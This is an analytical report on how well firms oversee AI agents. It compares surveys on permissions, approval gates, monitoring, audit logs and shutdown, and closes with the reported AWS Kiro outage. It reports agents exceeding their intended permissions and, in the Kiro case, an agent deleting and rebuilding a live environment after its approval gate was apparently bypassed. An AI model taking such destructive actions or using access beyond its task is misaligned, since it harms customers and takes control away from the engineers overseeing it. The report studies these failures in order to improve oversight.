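Agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's press release *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). This is the most quoted figure on permissions. It comes from the Zenity survey, which had 445 responses from IT and security professionals. Zenity helped write the questionnaire.

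The report's own summary, Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), uses narrower wording, reporting that agents at 53% of organisations did this "occasionally or sometimes". Another 8% of respondents said it never happened. The other 39% may have answered "rarely", "often" or "don't know", so the total share that has seen a violation is probably higher than 53%.

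An agent normally can't do anything its credentials don't permit. If the refund agent changes a customer's payout details when it was only supposed to issue refunds, that is probably because nobody removed its permission to edit customer records. The 53% therefore suggests that firms often grant more access than they intend. But the figure includes only violations that someone noticed, and a firm with good monitoring will notice more of them.

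EMA asked about the control more directly. Only 32.7% of its respondents said they gave agents least-privilege access, while 94% were at least moderately confident that their agents did not have too much access. At least 61% were therefore confident without using the standard method for limiting access. Some may have restricted their agents in other ways, such as by choosing tools that can only read data.

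The 33% figure is a share of respondents, though Cequence's security chief, Randolph Barr, described it as the share of agents with least privilege. The share of agents could be higher, because a firm that had restricted nine of its ten agents might reasonably have answered no.

About a third of respondents (34.2%) check an agent's authorisation at the moment it tries to act. Most others rely on standing permissions or periodic reviews. That reliance was the weakness in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's hypothetical attack, where the agent kept using access decisions made at start-up. Standing permissions may be enough for a simple agent with a £200 cap built into its payment tool.

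Respondents to the Token Security survey described their agents' permissions more favourably. Cloud Security Alliance found that 68% reviewed them and 66% had clear guardrails defining what agents may do. These results are compatible with EMA's because a firm can review an agent's broad access without reducing it, and a "guardrail" might be only an instruction in the prompt, which IMDA considers weaker than a limit in the tool.

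An agent that shares a login is hard to restrict or trace. The closest evidence on this comes from a survey of 235 senior security leaders at large enterprises by Cybersecurity Insiders and Saviynt, which sells identity-management software. Dataconomy reports that three-quarters had found unauthorised AI tools with credentials or elevated access that nobody was monitoring. The survey also found that 71% used AI tools with access to core business systems such as Salesforce and SAP, but only 16% governed that access effectively. These figures cover AI tools in general and don't show how many agents share a login with an employee or with each other.

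### Approval gates are common, but often partial

Firms seem to have made more progress with approval gates. In the Token Security survey, 53% of organisations let agents handle low-risk tasks alone but required human review for higher-risk actions. Dayos has a similar arrangement for its IT requests, where the agent resets passwords by itself but an engineer approves repairs. Only 13% of the surveyed organisations described their agents as fully autonomous.

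How often a gate stops an action depends on what each firm counts as low-risk. If the retailer counted any refund under £500 as low-risk, its gate would almost never stop anything. The survey also can't show whether reviewers read what they approve.

A newer and larger survey suggests that some firms give their agents broad authority. EY and Oxford Economics questioned 1,754 senior business and government leaders for a study released on 3 December 2026. *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that agents at 41% of these organisations could make or approve business decisions that the respondents considered material. About a fifth (21%) let agents initiate financial transactions, and 19% let them both sign contracts and carry them out.

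An agent could "initiate" a payment by preparing it for an accountant to release, so that wording allows for a separate approval step. A separate step is less likely when an agent can "make or approve" a decision, because the agent's own approval may be the only one. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as material.

*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey that appears to find even more freedom for AI systems. The research company Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, apparently for the consultancy Avanade, whose chief executive comments on the results. For each of five kinds of AI, 54% to 59% said their teams' systems could act within defined rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval.

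This wording combines two different situations. Defined rules are a control, and a refund agent that can pay up to £50 without review is not worryingly unsupervised. The five kinds of AI also include robotic process automation, which mostly means fixed scripts installed so that nobody has to review each step. It scored 56%, almost the same as the 59% for conversational AI and virtual agents. Such similar results suggest that many respondents did not distinguish carefully between the technologies.

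Pogorelec also reports that 87% of these decision-makers want a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. This doesn't mean that 87% lack adequate controls. Part of the complaint may be that the existing approval process is too slow, since the same percentage said AI projects needed faster authorisation. The share wanting a better way was 70% at companies with revenue above $5 billion and 90% at smaller ones, which fits the UK finding that larger firms have more security in place.

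### Monitoring and audit logs

Deloitte surveyed 3,235 technology and business leaders in 24 countries, the largest sample of such leaders asked specifically about oversight of agents. All were directly involved in their organisations' AI programmes, and only 21% said they had a mature governance model for agents. This survey is separate from Deloitte's study of 501 US leaders.

Deloitte's description of mature governance includes clear boundaries between what an agent may decide and what needs human approval, real-time monitoring that flags unusual behaviour, and audit trails that capture the full chain of an agent's actions. Official guidance lists nearly the same controls. But respondents gave a single rating for all of these controls together, so the survey does not show which ones a firm lacks. For example, a firm with clear boundaries and complete logs but no live alarms might call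 its governance immature.

The sample also includes organisations with little to govern. Of the organisations surveyed, 74% expected to use agents at least moderately by 2027, which implies that about a quarter expected to use them less than that. The other 79% therefore can't all be firms that have deployed agents and neglected oversight.

Other surveys report on individual controls. In the Token Security survey, 59% of organisations described their monitoring as periodic. In EY's December survey, 52% said they used real-time oversight for most or all of their agents. Both could be accurate, since firms can combine live alarms with a weekly review. But the surveys also had different groups of respondents, and business leaders may believe monitoring is live when the security team knows that someone only checks a dashboard once a week.

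Periodic checks may still be enough for the agents that only draft text.

On audit logs, EMA asked whether respondents could easily and completely produce a record of everything a specific agent had done in the previous 30 days, and 46% said they could not. This is a better test than asking whether a firm "has logging", because it is about what the firm can produce. It is also strict. A firm that needed two days to assemble the record could not do so "easily", though its log might still meet the definition used here. Some of the roughly 54% who did not report a problem have probably never tried to produce such a record.

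### Stopping an agent and cleaning up afterwards

Two surveys appear to disagree about whether firms can stop their agents. In EY's December survey, 65% of respondents said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately, while 32.2% in EMA's survey said they could use automated mechanisms to detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes.

Much of the gap comes from a difference between the questions. EY's is about whether a firm can shut an agent off, while EMA's also requires the firm to notice the problem. Suppose the retailer's supervisor can revoke the refund agent's payment key in ten seconds but first hears of the trouble when the office opens at nine. The retailer would pass EY's test and fail EMA's. If both surveys are roughly right, many firms can shut an agent off but lack the alerts they need to know when to do it.

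Nearly 55% of EMA's respondents said they would need hours and manual steps to find a problem with an agent. Another 8% would find it at a scheduled review, and 4% only after it had caused measurable harm. In the Zenity survey, 58% reported that detection and response take five hours or longer. An agent that issues 100 refunds an hour could make 500 wrong payments in five hours.

Both figures come from surveys rather than drills, and they leave some doubt. EMA's sample is small enough that the true figure could be six or seven points above or below 32%, even if the respondents were randomly selected. EY surveyed senior leaders, who may have heard that an off switch exists without seeing anyone use it.

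Firms seem weakest at retiring agents. In the Token Security survey, 59% of firms clearly documented each agent's purpose at setup, but only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% were highly confident that they fully retired them. SecurityInfoWatch reports that 30% of the agent pilots in EMA's survey had been paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned, and that many kept access to live systems because nobody had cleaned them up.

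This pattern makes sense if firms add controls when somebody needs them to get an agent running. An employee who wants an agent to have access to the order system has to explain what the agent is for, and will keep asking until they get it. Nobody has the same reason to follow up on the paperwork for an agent that is no longer useful.

### Written policies are ahead of working controls

How many firms have controls depends on what counts as a control. An EY survey from September 2026 covered 202 senior AI decision-makers at US public companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Neely (2026), in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, reports that 98% had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% said they could not detect unauthorised agents in their own systems.

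At least 24% of these companies therefore had a policy but no way to find out whether agents were breaking it. Some of the other 74% may be wrong to believe they can detect unauthorised agents, and may not realise this until someone finds one by accident.

A general AI policy also may not cover agents. Among the 91% of companies that used agents, 49% said they had not adapted their governance framework for agents, according to EconoTimes. An older policy might tell staff not to paste customer data into a chatbot but not cover who may give an agent a payment key. Neely describes the 91% as "piloting or deploying" agents, so some of these companies may have had no agent in live use when they answered.

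EY's December survey used a much stricter measure. Only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery capabilities across most or all agents, a combination that EY calls an "agentic chain of control".

This is the most alarming figure in any of the surveys, but it needs careful interpretation. Since 52% of organisations had real-time oversight and 65% could halt an agent immediately, at least 17% had both. At least 11% therefore had two of the most important controls and still fell short of EY's standard, perhaps because they couldn't restore what an agent had damaged, or could do so for only some agents.

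Among organisations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 62% of those without the full chain said they had stopped every such action from taking effect, compared with 77% of those with it. The difference is in the expected direction, but only about 105 respondents, or 6%, had the full chain. The 62% figure suggests that many firms catch mistakes in simpler ways, such as having an employee check the agent's work.

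### Did deployment come first?

All these figures describe controls on the day of the survey, but they also show that some firms deployed first. If a firm has an agent in live use and lacks a control that the agent needs, it deployed before building that control. Some firms that now have the control will also have added it after deploying. So among firms with live agents, the share that lacks a necessary control is a minimum for the share that deployed before building it.

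This reasoning works only if the respondents have live agents. EMA included organisations that were still evaluating agents, and Deloitte included some that made little use of them. The reasoning also assumes that the firm needs the control, which is doubtful if its agents only read documents. The snapshots support the claim that many firms deployed agents before they had every recommended control, but they don't provide a reliable percentage.

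A few surveys addressed more directly whether deployment came before oversight. Monte Carlo, which sells software for monitoring data and AI systems, surveyed 260 practitioners, and 64% said their firm had deployed agents before it was ready. Engineers said so more often than other respondents.

The engineers' answers deserve some extra weight, because engineers are more likely than senior executives to know if the alarms weren't connected at launch. But engineers may also be harder to satisfy, since they often want more time before a release and other people bear most of the commercial cost of waiting. "Ready" is also vague. Engineers could fairly say that a firm wasn't ready because its customer records were messy, even if its permissions and logs were excellent.

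In EY's September survey, which used more specific wording, 47% of the decision-makers said they knew their organisation had bypassed governance processes to deploy AI faster (Gonzalez, 2026, *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*). This is strong evidence that organisations sometimes put speed ahead of governance, since respondents had a reason to deny it. But they could answer yes because of a single skipped form in several years, and the question covers all AI, not just agents.

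Bypassing a process is also different from deploying before one exists. These companies had a procedure and chose not to follow it. Building controls earlier would not have helped them much, because managers could bypass the controls they already had.

EY's March poll of technology leaders is weaker evidence than its headline suggests. It found that 85% put speed to market ahead of exhaustive AI vetting, but few managers in any industry would choose exhaustive checks over launching a product, and someone who prefers speed to exhaustive vetting may still insist on a thorough check. *The Velocity Paradox* reports that 97% of the executives considered pursuing autonomous AI a high or essential priority, but the poll defined autonomous AI as systems able to perform any intellectual task at or above human level, which would exclude a refund agent.

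Other evidence suggests that many firms do have some oversight before they deploy AI. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reports two surveys. In IBM's, 77% of technology executives said AI adoption had outpaced governance. In the other, by the compliance-software company OneTrust, 96% of respondents said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI project. Requirements can only slow a project if they already exist, so almost all of the firms in OneTrust's survey had at least some oversight before deployment.

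IBM's question compares the speed of adoption with the speed of governance, so it doesn't establish which came first. A firm could build strong controls before deploying its first two agents, then add forty more faster than it extended those controls. Its executives would truthfully say that adoption had outpaced governance.

Checks before launch also seem to make a difference. Neely reports that in EY's September survey, 92% of organisations that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and that the reviews changed deployment decisions. Firms may have reviewed their riskiest projects, so the rate for other projects could be lower. Even so, a company that skips the review is probably launching some systems that it would otherwise have fixed or delayed.

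EY's December results suggest that some firms match an agent's freedom to their controls. Among organisations with the full chain of control (monitoring, detection and recovery across most of their agents), 54% were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33% of the rest. The first group may have built its controls and then felt safe enough to relax its approval requirements, but it is equally possible that these firms gave agents access to money first and added the controls after a scare. The 33% don't fit the pattern as well, because they would accept unapproved transactions without the full chain in place.

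The table gives the best available figure for each control. All the figures are self-reported, and the samples and wording differ too much for small differences between rows to mean anything.

| Control | Share that has it | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI security practice | 24% | UK businesses using, adopting or considering any kind of AI | DSIT and the Home Office |
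| Agent inventory | 53% | Organisations with an automated, centralised inventory | SecurityInfoWatch |
| Named owners | 15% | Organisations where more than three-quarters of agents have an owner | Cloud Security Alliance |
| Permissions | 33% | Organisations that give agents least-privilege access | SecurityInfoWatch |
| Approval gates | 53% | Organisations that review higher-risk actions and let agents do low-risk tasks alone | Cloud Security Alliance |
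| Audit log | At most 54% | Organisations that can easily and completely list one agent's actions over 30 days | SecurityInfoWatch |
| Monitoring | 52% | Organisations with real-time oversight of most or all agents | EconoTimes |
| Incident response: off switch | 65% | Organisations that can halt an agent or revoke its access immediately | EconoTimes |
| Incident response: detection and containment | 32% | Organisations that can do both within minutes, automatically | SecurityInfoWatch |
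| Retirement | 21% | Organisations with a formal decommissioning process | Cloud Security Alliance |
| Monitoring, detection and recovery together | 6% | Organisations with all three across most or all agents | EconoTimes |

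## How far can the surveys be trusted?

Three surveys conducted between September 2025 and January 2026 give different figures for the share of firms that had an incident involving an AI agent in the past year. Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, reports 88%. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports 65% in a survey Token Security commissioned. Its slightly earlier survey for Zenity found 47%.

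Much of the variation in the surveys' incident figures probably comes from what each survey counted as an incident and whom it asked. The figures on controls have the same problems.

### What counts as an incident?

Gravitee's question was the broadest. According to CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026), Gravitee asked whether organisations had "experienced or suspected" a security or data privacy incident related to an agent. A retailer that suspected its refund agent of leaking a customer's address could truthfully answer yes, even if an investigation later found that the courier was to blame.

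A smaller survey suggests how much broad wording can raise the reported rate of incidents. VentureBeat's *The agent security gap* found that 54% of 107 respondents in June 2026 reported an incident or a near-miss. Only 18% had a confirmed incident, while the other 36% had caught the problem before it did any harm. Gravitee's 88% includes suspected incidents, which aren't the same as near-misses, so it can't simply be cut by two-thirds, but the confirmed share could be much lower.

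Gravitee itself has since dropped the word "suspected". Its press release about the same survey, *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026), describes the answers as reports of "security breaches and data leaks".

The Cloud Security Alliance's survey with Token Security covered incidents involving "an AI agent or autonomous workflow", which might include an ordinary script emailing the wrong mailing list. The Zenity survey covered only agents. The two surveys otherwise look similar. The alliance ran both online, and both sponsors helped write the questions. The 18-point difference between their results is far too large to be chance in samples of more than 400. The wider wording could explain it, but firms were probably also using more agents by January, and a different mix of people may have answered.

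Gravitee surveyed only firms with at least 250 employees. Larger firms tend to run more agents, and a firm with more agents is more likely to have at least one incident, even if it oversees each agent just as carefully. If each agent independently has a 2% chance of an incident in a year, a firm with 10 agents has an 18% chance of at least one. With 37 agents, about the average in Gravitee's survey, the chance is 53%, and with 100 it is 87%. VentureBeat's results fit this pattern, as 49% of firms with up to 1,000 employees reported an incident or near-miss, compared with 63% of larger firms.

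| Survey | Share | What counted | Who answered | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitee | 88% | Security or privacy incident, experienced or suspected | 750 senior technology staff in the US and UK, at firms with 250 or more employees | Gravitee, which sells agent management |
| Cloud Security Alliance, with Token Security | 65% | Security incident involving an agent or autonomous workflow | 418 IT and security professionals, at organisations of various sizes | Token Security, which sells agent security |
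| VentureBeat | 54% (18% confirmed) | Confirmed incident or near-miss | 107 respondents at organisations with more than 100 employees | VentureBeat, a trade publication |
| Cloud Security Alliance, with Zenity | 47% | Security incident involving an agent | 445 IT and security professionals, at organisations of various sizes | Zenity, which sells agent security |

Differences in wording don't fully explain why the surveys' figures vary. "Breach" should be a narrower term than "incident", and NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) reports an agent-related breach at only one in five organisations. But a survey by the software company AvePoint found breaches at 88.4%, according to Enterprise DNA, which is as high as Gravitee's figure for experienced and suspected incidents combined. AvePoint's respondents gave almost the same answer, 89.5%, for generative AI in general, so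 many of them may not have separated agents from other AI. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) reports the highest figure, with 98% of organisations having had a "disruptive" incident.

In the Token Security survey, every respondent whose organisation had an incident, about 270 people, reported a material impact on the business. This is particularly hard to believe because real incidents are rarely so uniform, and in VentureBeat's survey near-misses were twice as common as confirmed incidents. Respondents may have ignored minor incidents, or the answer options may have led them to pick some form of harm.

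The surveys therefore don't establish an incident rate. Incidents are probably not rare among firms that use agents heavily, though, since even VentureBeat's confirmed cases and NeuralTrust's breaches affect about a fifth of respondents. But an incident rate can't show whether firms deployed agents before building oversight, because a firm can have an incident despite having every control in place before launch, or avoid one by luck with no controls at all.

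### IBM's 54 incidents per firm

IBM (2026) counted incidents instead of asking whether a firm had any, and reported an average of 54 per organisation in a year. It defines an incident as an unintended or harmful occurrence that required human correction. If the refund agent gets a customer's name wrong in an email and a clerk corrects it, that counts as an incident, even though the correction is a sign that some oversight was working.

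The firms surveyed were very large. According to the full study, IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), they had about 33,500 employees on average. They expected to run an average of 1,661 agents each by 2027, 38% more than at the time of the survey. That implies they had roughly 1,200 agents each when surveyed, and one incident a year for every 22 agents. A few huge firms can pull up averages like these, so the typical firm may have had far fewer than 54 incidents.

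About 17% of the incidents, or roughly nine per firm, took more than four hours to contain. IBM also reports that 37% led to data exposure or a security breach. Its press release gives this as a share of those serious incidents, but the full study can be read as applying it to all incidents. The average firm had about three exposures or breaches in a year on the first reading and 20 on the second.

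### Who pays and who answers

Gravitee, Token Security and Zenity all sell products that a firm might buy after reading that agents are out of control. A sponsor can influence a survey without inventing results, by choosing broad questions, putting the most alarming answer in the headline, or leaving a dull one unpublished. Gravitee's chief executive told CSO Online that the research started from the hypothesis that businesses had not caught up with governing their agents, and that the results validated it.

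The same survey produced the widely repeated claim that large firms in the US and UK run three million agents. Gravitee multiplied the survey's average of 36.9 agents per firm by 85,250, the estimated number of businesses with at least 250 employees in the two countries. This assumes that large businesses run as many agents on average as the firms surveyed. Official surveys found that only 37% of such businesses in the US and 45% in the UK used AI of any kind. If those businesses ran 36.9 agents each and the rest ran none, the total would be about 1.2 million.

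Gravitee reported in its release that 47% of these agents are unmonitored, while CSO Online reported 53%. The figures add up to 100%, so someone probably mistook the monitored share for the unmonitored one. Gravitee's results by industry range from 42% to 50%, which suggests that 47% is correct. CSO Online also quoted the head of a security-training firm, who was sure the true share was higher than 53%.

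Token Security and Zenity sell similar products, but their survey results were 18 points apart, so sponsorship alone doesn't determine the result. Nearly all the sponsors benefit from high figures, though, so averaging their surveys won't remove the bias.

Recruitment can push the figures up as well. Most of these surveys find their respondents online, and a security manager whose firm has just had an incident has more reason to fill in a questionnaire about incidents. Suppose 300 of 1,000 firms had an incident. If 30% of those firms respond but only 10% of the others do, 90 of the 160 responses will come from firms with an incident. The measured rate would be 56% when the true rate is 30%, and inviting ten times as many firms would not change that. On online panels that pay their members, some people will also claim a job title they don't have in order to qualify.

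Senior respondents may not know the answers. In IBM's survey of 2,000 technology executives, 70% said that teams were deploying technology faster than IT could track. Executives who can't track deployments can't count the incidents that follow, especially minor ones that a clerk fixes in a few minutes. The average of 54 incidents is therefore probably based on estimates. Engineers would know more about their own agents but less about everyone else's, so a good survey would ask both executives and engineers.

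Even specialists may struggle to tell whether an agent was responsible. Arkose Labs reports that only 26% of organisations were very confident they could prove an agent's involvement in a security or fraud incident. In the Zenity survey, 16% of respondents were highly confident they could detect agent-specific threats, and 44% had little or no confidence. Some firms that reported no incident must have missed one.

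Vague terms add to the uncertainty. One firm may call its governance "mature" because it has a policy and a committee, while another may use the word only after it has rehearsed shutting down an agent. IBM used a better method, scoring each organisation on seven features, including named ownership, access controls, monitoring and rollback procedures. But the scores still depend on what executives believe about those features.

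Those beliefs can be badly wrong. In the Token Security survey, many organisations that claimed high visibility of their agents had also found unknown ones. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) suggests that this is partly because a team may know enough about its agents to run them day to day without being sure that it knows about all of them. Someone with only that working knowledge could reasonably claim high visibility, but it isn't enough to compile an agent inventory.

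### Firms that look harder find more

Sinch, which sells software for communicating with customers, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries, according to *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*. Among organisations that had put a customer-facing agent into live use, 74% had shut one down or rolled it back because of a governance failure. Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) puts the share at 81% among organisations that described their guardrails as fully mature.

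Better controls could produce this result without causing more failures, because they help firms notice the failures that occur. Suppose that among 100 retailers with poor monitoring, 90 have an agent that leaks customer data but only 50 notice. Among another 100 with good monitoring, 70 have a leak and 65 notice. If every retailer that notices a leak shuts its agent down, the rollback rate is 65% in the well-monitored group and 50% in the other, even though fewer agents in the well-monitored group leaked data.

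Sinch considers this kind of detection bias the most likely explanation, but its figures don't rule out others. Firms with mature guardrails are more likely to have a working way to shut an agent down. Sinch asked whether a firm had ever rolled back an agent, so firms that have run agents longer have had more time to do so. Some firms may have built their guardrails because of a rollback. If detection bias were the only cause, technology companies, which presumably monitor their software well, should have had a high rollback rate, but theirs was the lowest of any industry, at 66%.

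A better test would count failures that outsiders discovered, such as leaks that customers reported, because these depend less on the firm's own monitoring.

Sinch also argues that confidence is no protection, since 75% of the organisations that felt confident about their readiness had rolled back an agent. But 90% of respondents felt confident, so their rate would be close to the overall 74% whether or not confidence made a difference. Testing the claim requires comparing them with the 10% who weren't confident.

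About 17% of organisations in Sinch's survey said they had withdrawn a live agent because it lacked auditability. Unless their logs broke after launch, these organisations deployed the agent without an adequate audit log. The true share that did so may be higher, because respondents seem to have given only one reason each, and a firm that chose "data leakage" may have lacked an adequate log too.

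Other surveys find fewer problems at firms with better controls. The IBM Institute for Business Value reports 25% fewer incidents at organisations that build controls into their AI systems. It also reports that these organisations run 16 times as many agents as those that rely on manual governance. If both figures compare totals for the same groups, the organisations with built-in controls have less than a twentieth as many incidents per agent, which seems implausibly low. The institute warns that its results show associations and don't prove cause and effect.

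VentureBeat found incidents or near-misses at 64% of organisations where some agents share credentials, compared with 41% of those where every agent has its own. Only 22 organisations were in the second group, so the 23-point difference has a margin of error of about 23 points. Okta, which sells identity software, reports in *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) that organisations with more mature governance of agent identities have fewer unsanctioned AI tools and contain misbehaving agents faster.

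If firms with good controls also notice more of their incidents, comparisons of reported incidents understate how much the controls help. Sinch's higher rollback rate and IBM's lower incident count could then both be accurate. A board or regulator that judged firms by their reported incidents would then penalise those that monitor their agents most closely.

### A constant gap can hide firms that catch up

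Repeated surveys can mislead even if every answer is accurate. Suppose every firm adds the controls it needs exactly one year after deploying its first agent. The number of firms with agents triples each year, from 100 to 300 to 900, and then growth almost stops.

| Year | Firms with agents | Firms with controls | Share with controls | Firms without controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 100 |
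| 2 | 300 | 100 | 33% | 200 |
| 3 | 900 | 300 | 33% | 600 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 100 |

Surveys in the second and third years both find that a third of firms have controls. Every firm that lacked controls in the second year has them by the third, but 600 newcomers without controls have taken their place. In the fourth year the share jumps to 90%, although no firm has changed its behaviour. A reader who saw only these shares could wrongly conclude that firms made no progress between the second and third years, and that a new law or a frightening incident caused the later rise.

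If the number of firms using agents multiplies by *g* each year and each firm adds controls *L* years after deploying, the share with controls settles at 1/*g*^*L*. A share of 33% could therefore mean a lag of one year if the number of firms triples every year, or about 3.4 years if it grows by 38% a year. Readers can't tell which lag is correct from a survey that measures only the share.

Even if every firm in the example eventually catches up, the lag can harm customers in the meantime. In the third year, 600 firms run agents without the controls they need, three times as many as the year before. The remedy depends on the cause of the lag. If firms reliably catch up within a year, the priority is to protect customers during that first year, perhaps by limiting what new agents can do. If many never catch up, someone has to require them to add the controls.

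Survey companies could also ask when each firm first deployed an agent, then compare firms that deployed two years ago with firms that deployed last month. If the earlier group had far more controls, that would suggest that firms add them after deployment, although the group would not include firms that abandoned their agents after an accident.

### A study that would settle the order

A study of oversight lag should start with a random sample of firms from an official business register, including firms that don't have agents yet. The sample should have a larger share of big firms than the register does, because they use the most agents. Researchers should return to all the firms every few months for two or three years, so that they would see agents go live as it happened rather than rely on managers' memories.

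The study should follow each agent separately, since a firm may have excellent controls on its refund agent and none on an agent built by its marketing team. For each agent, researchers would record the first day it acted on live data or dealt with customers, what it was allowed to do, and every later increase in its permissions. They would also record when each control began to work, which they could establish with test alarms and shutdown drills.

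System records can confirm many of these dates. Login systems record when someone created an agent's credentials, and payment systems record the agent's first refund. Researchers could ask the firm to reconstruct everything the agent did on a randomly chosen day. They could also submit a false refund claim to test the approval gate. They would also need to scan for unsanctioned agents, which won't be on any list the firm provides.

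Some controls will still be missing when the study ends, and leaving them out would make the lag look too short. If three firms add an audit log after 30, 60 and 90 days and a fourth still has none after 400, the average for the first three is 60 days, but the median for all four is 75. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and their statistical methods would work here too.

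The claim that firms deploy agents before building the oversight they need would have strong support if most agents ran for several months without controls they needed from the first day. It would be much weaker if those controls were usually ready at launch and firms were slow to add only controls that low-risk agents don't need.

Such a study would be difficult to run. Firms with something to hide would refuse to take part, and those that agreed might improve their controls because researchers were watching. Firms with the worst oversight would also have the worst records. For example, a retailer without an audit log may be unable to show when its agent first issued a refund, so researchers might need data from its payment company or cloud provider.

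### Evidence from systems and company reports

Telemetry, data that software records automatically, avoids some of the problems with surveys because it doesn't depend on what executives remember or want to admit. *2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026) describes research by the cloud-security company Orca Security, which used its own platform's records of AI software, services and agent deployments at more than 1,200 organisations in the second quarter of 2026.

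But Orca's customers already pay for cloud security, so their controls are probably better than average. Orca also sells products to fix the weaknesses it reports. Its platform can detect an exposed credential more easily than whether a supervisor reads refund requests before approving them. Records from a single quarter are another snapshot, though a company with this kind of access could follow the same organisations over time and date many of the changes.

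The largest review of company disclosures is Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), which presents the results of their AI Company Data Initiative. It covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors and uses public disclosures and companies' survey answers, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*.

Fierce Network's *AI governance gap widens as enterprises race to deploy agentic AI* reports that only 12.4% of the companies said they had a policy to ensure that a human oversees their AI systems, and that 87% had not publicly committed to any named framework for governing AI. The reviewers found policies and committees more often than evidence of monitoring, dedicated resources or ways to escalate problems. This fits EY's finding that written policies are far more common than working controls.

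The 12.4% is far below the figure in the Token Security survey, in which 77% of organisations required human review for most tasks or at least for riskier ones. The groups differ, and the disclosure review covers all AI, not only agents. The method also matters, because respondents to an anonymous survey can claim a control that barely works, and a disclosure review can miss a good control that a company never mentions in public. Thomson Reuters writes that 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments", but a review based largely on public information can show only that most of them didn't disclose any.

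Unlike anonymous surveys, company reports carry dates and can be checked by outsiders. By reviewing the same companies every year, the initiative could find out when each one first disclosed a control. But companies have little reason to publish the other dates needed to calculate the oversight lag.

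## Which controls were missing when agents caused damage?

Unlike most surveys and company reports, accounts of individual failures can show which controls a firm had on a particular day and which it added afterwards. In the best-documented failures, an agent had more access than its task required, and nothing made it wait before deleting something. In two of them, a suitable control already existed but covered only the route that people normally took.

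### The AWS Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer stopped working in mainland China. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, use the tool to track their AWS spending. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent.

Engineers had let Kiro make changes to the system, according to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's report. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment (the servers and settings that a service runs on), and the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to The Stack, a senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and that the result was "entirely foreseeable".

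Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people before it can push changes, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*. But it had the permissions of the engineer using it, and someone's error had made those broader than expected. An Amazon spokesperson also told The Stack that the engineer was using a role (a bundle of access rights) with broader permissions than expected.

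Amazon rejected the newspaper's explanation in a public statement, blaming user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the event was extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. The statement calls the interruption brief but doesn't give its length. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. The reports of the deletion and the 13-hour interruption therefore rest on the newspaper's unnamed sources, who also told it about an internal postmortem, a written review of what went wrong.

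The same sources described another outage, which TechTarget links to Amazon Q, a different AI coding tool. Amazon says the claim that a second event "impacted AWS" is entirely false. That denial does not rule out an incident that never reached an AWS service, so both the employees' account and Amazon's could be true.

### Could any tool have caused it?

According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem.

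Amazon is right about the permissions. A properly limited role would have stopped Kiro from deleting the live environment, just as it would have stopped an engineer. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in live systems, and that nothing, "AI or not", should have so much access without peer review.

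The permissions made the deletion possible, but they don't explain why it was chosen. A fixed script deletes an environment only if a programmer wrote that step. An engineer could delete a live system to fix a fault in it, but would probably expect an outage and try something less drastic. Suppose engineers with an overly broad role choose a destructive fix once in 10,000 jobs, and agents with the same role do so once in 1,000. Over 20,000 jobs, engineers would cause about two outages and agents about 20. "Any tool" with that role could have caused an outage, but using agents instead of engineers would account for about 18 of the 20.

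Those rates are invented, and nobody has published actual figures. Without real rates, Amazon can't show that Kiro's involvement was a coincidence, and its critics can't show how much Kiro added to the risk.

Amazon has explained the permissions failure but not why the approval gate didn't prevent the deletion. The company told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action, unless the user has configured it otherwise. A broad role doesn't switch that request off. So the engineer either approved the deletion, perhaps without reading the request closely, or had set Kiro to go ahead without asking. The employee's description of engineers who let the agent work without intervening fits the second explanation better. In that case, both the permissions and the approval gate failed.

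Even if Amazon is right, its argument implies that AWS let an agent work on a live system without anyone checking the role it would inherit, so it doesn't show that oversight was adequate.

Amazon says it has since added numerous safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access (access to live systems). Kiro was already working on a live service before that review became mandatory. The oversight lag is unknown because Amazon's statement doesn't specify when Kiro first got production access or when the rule took effect.

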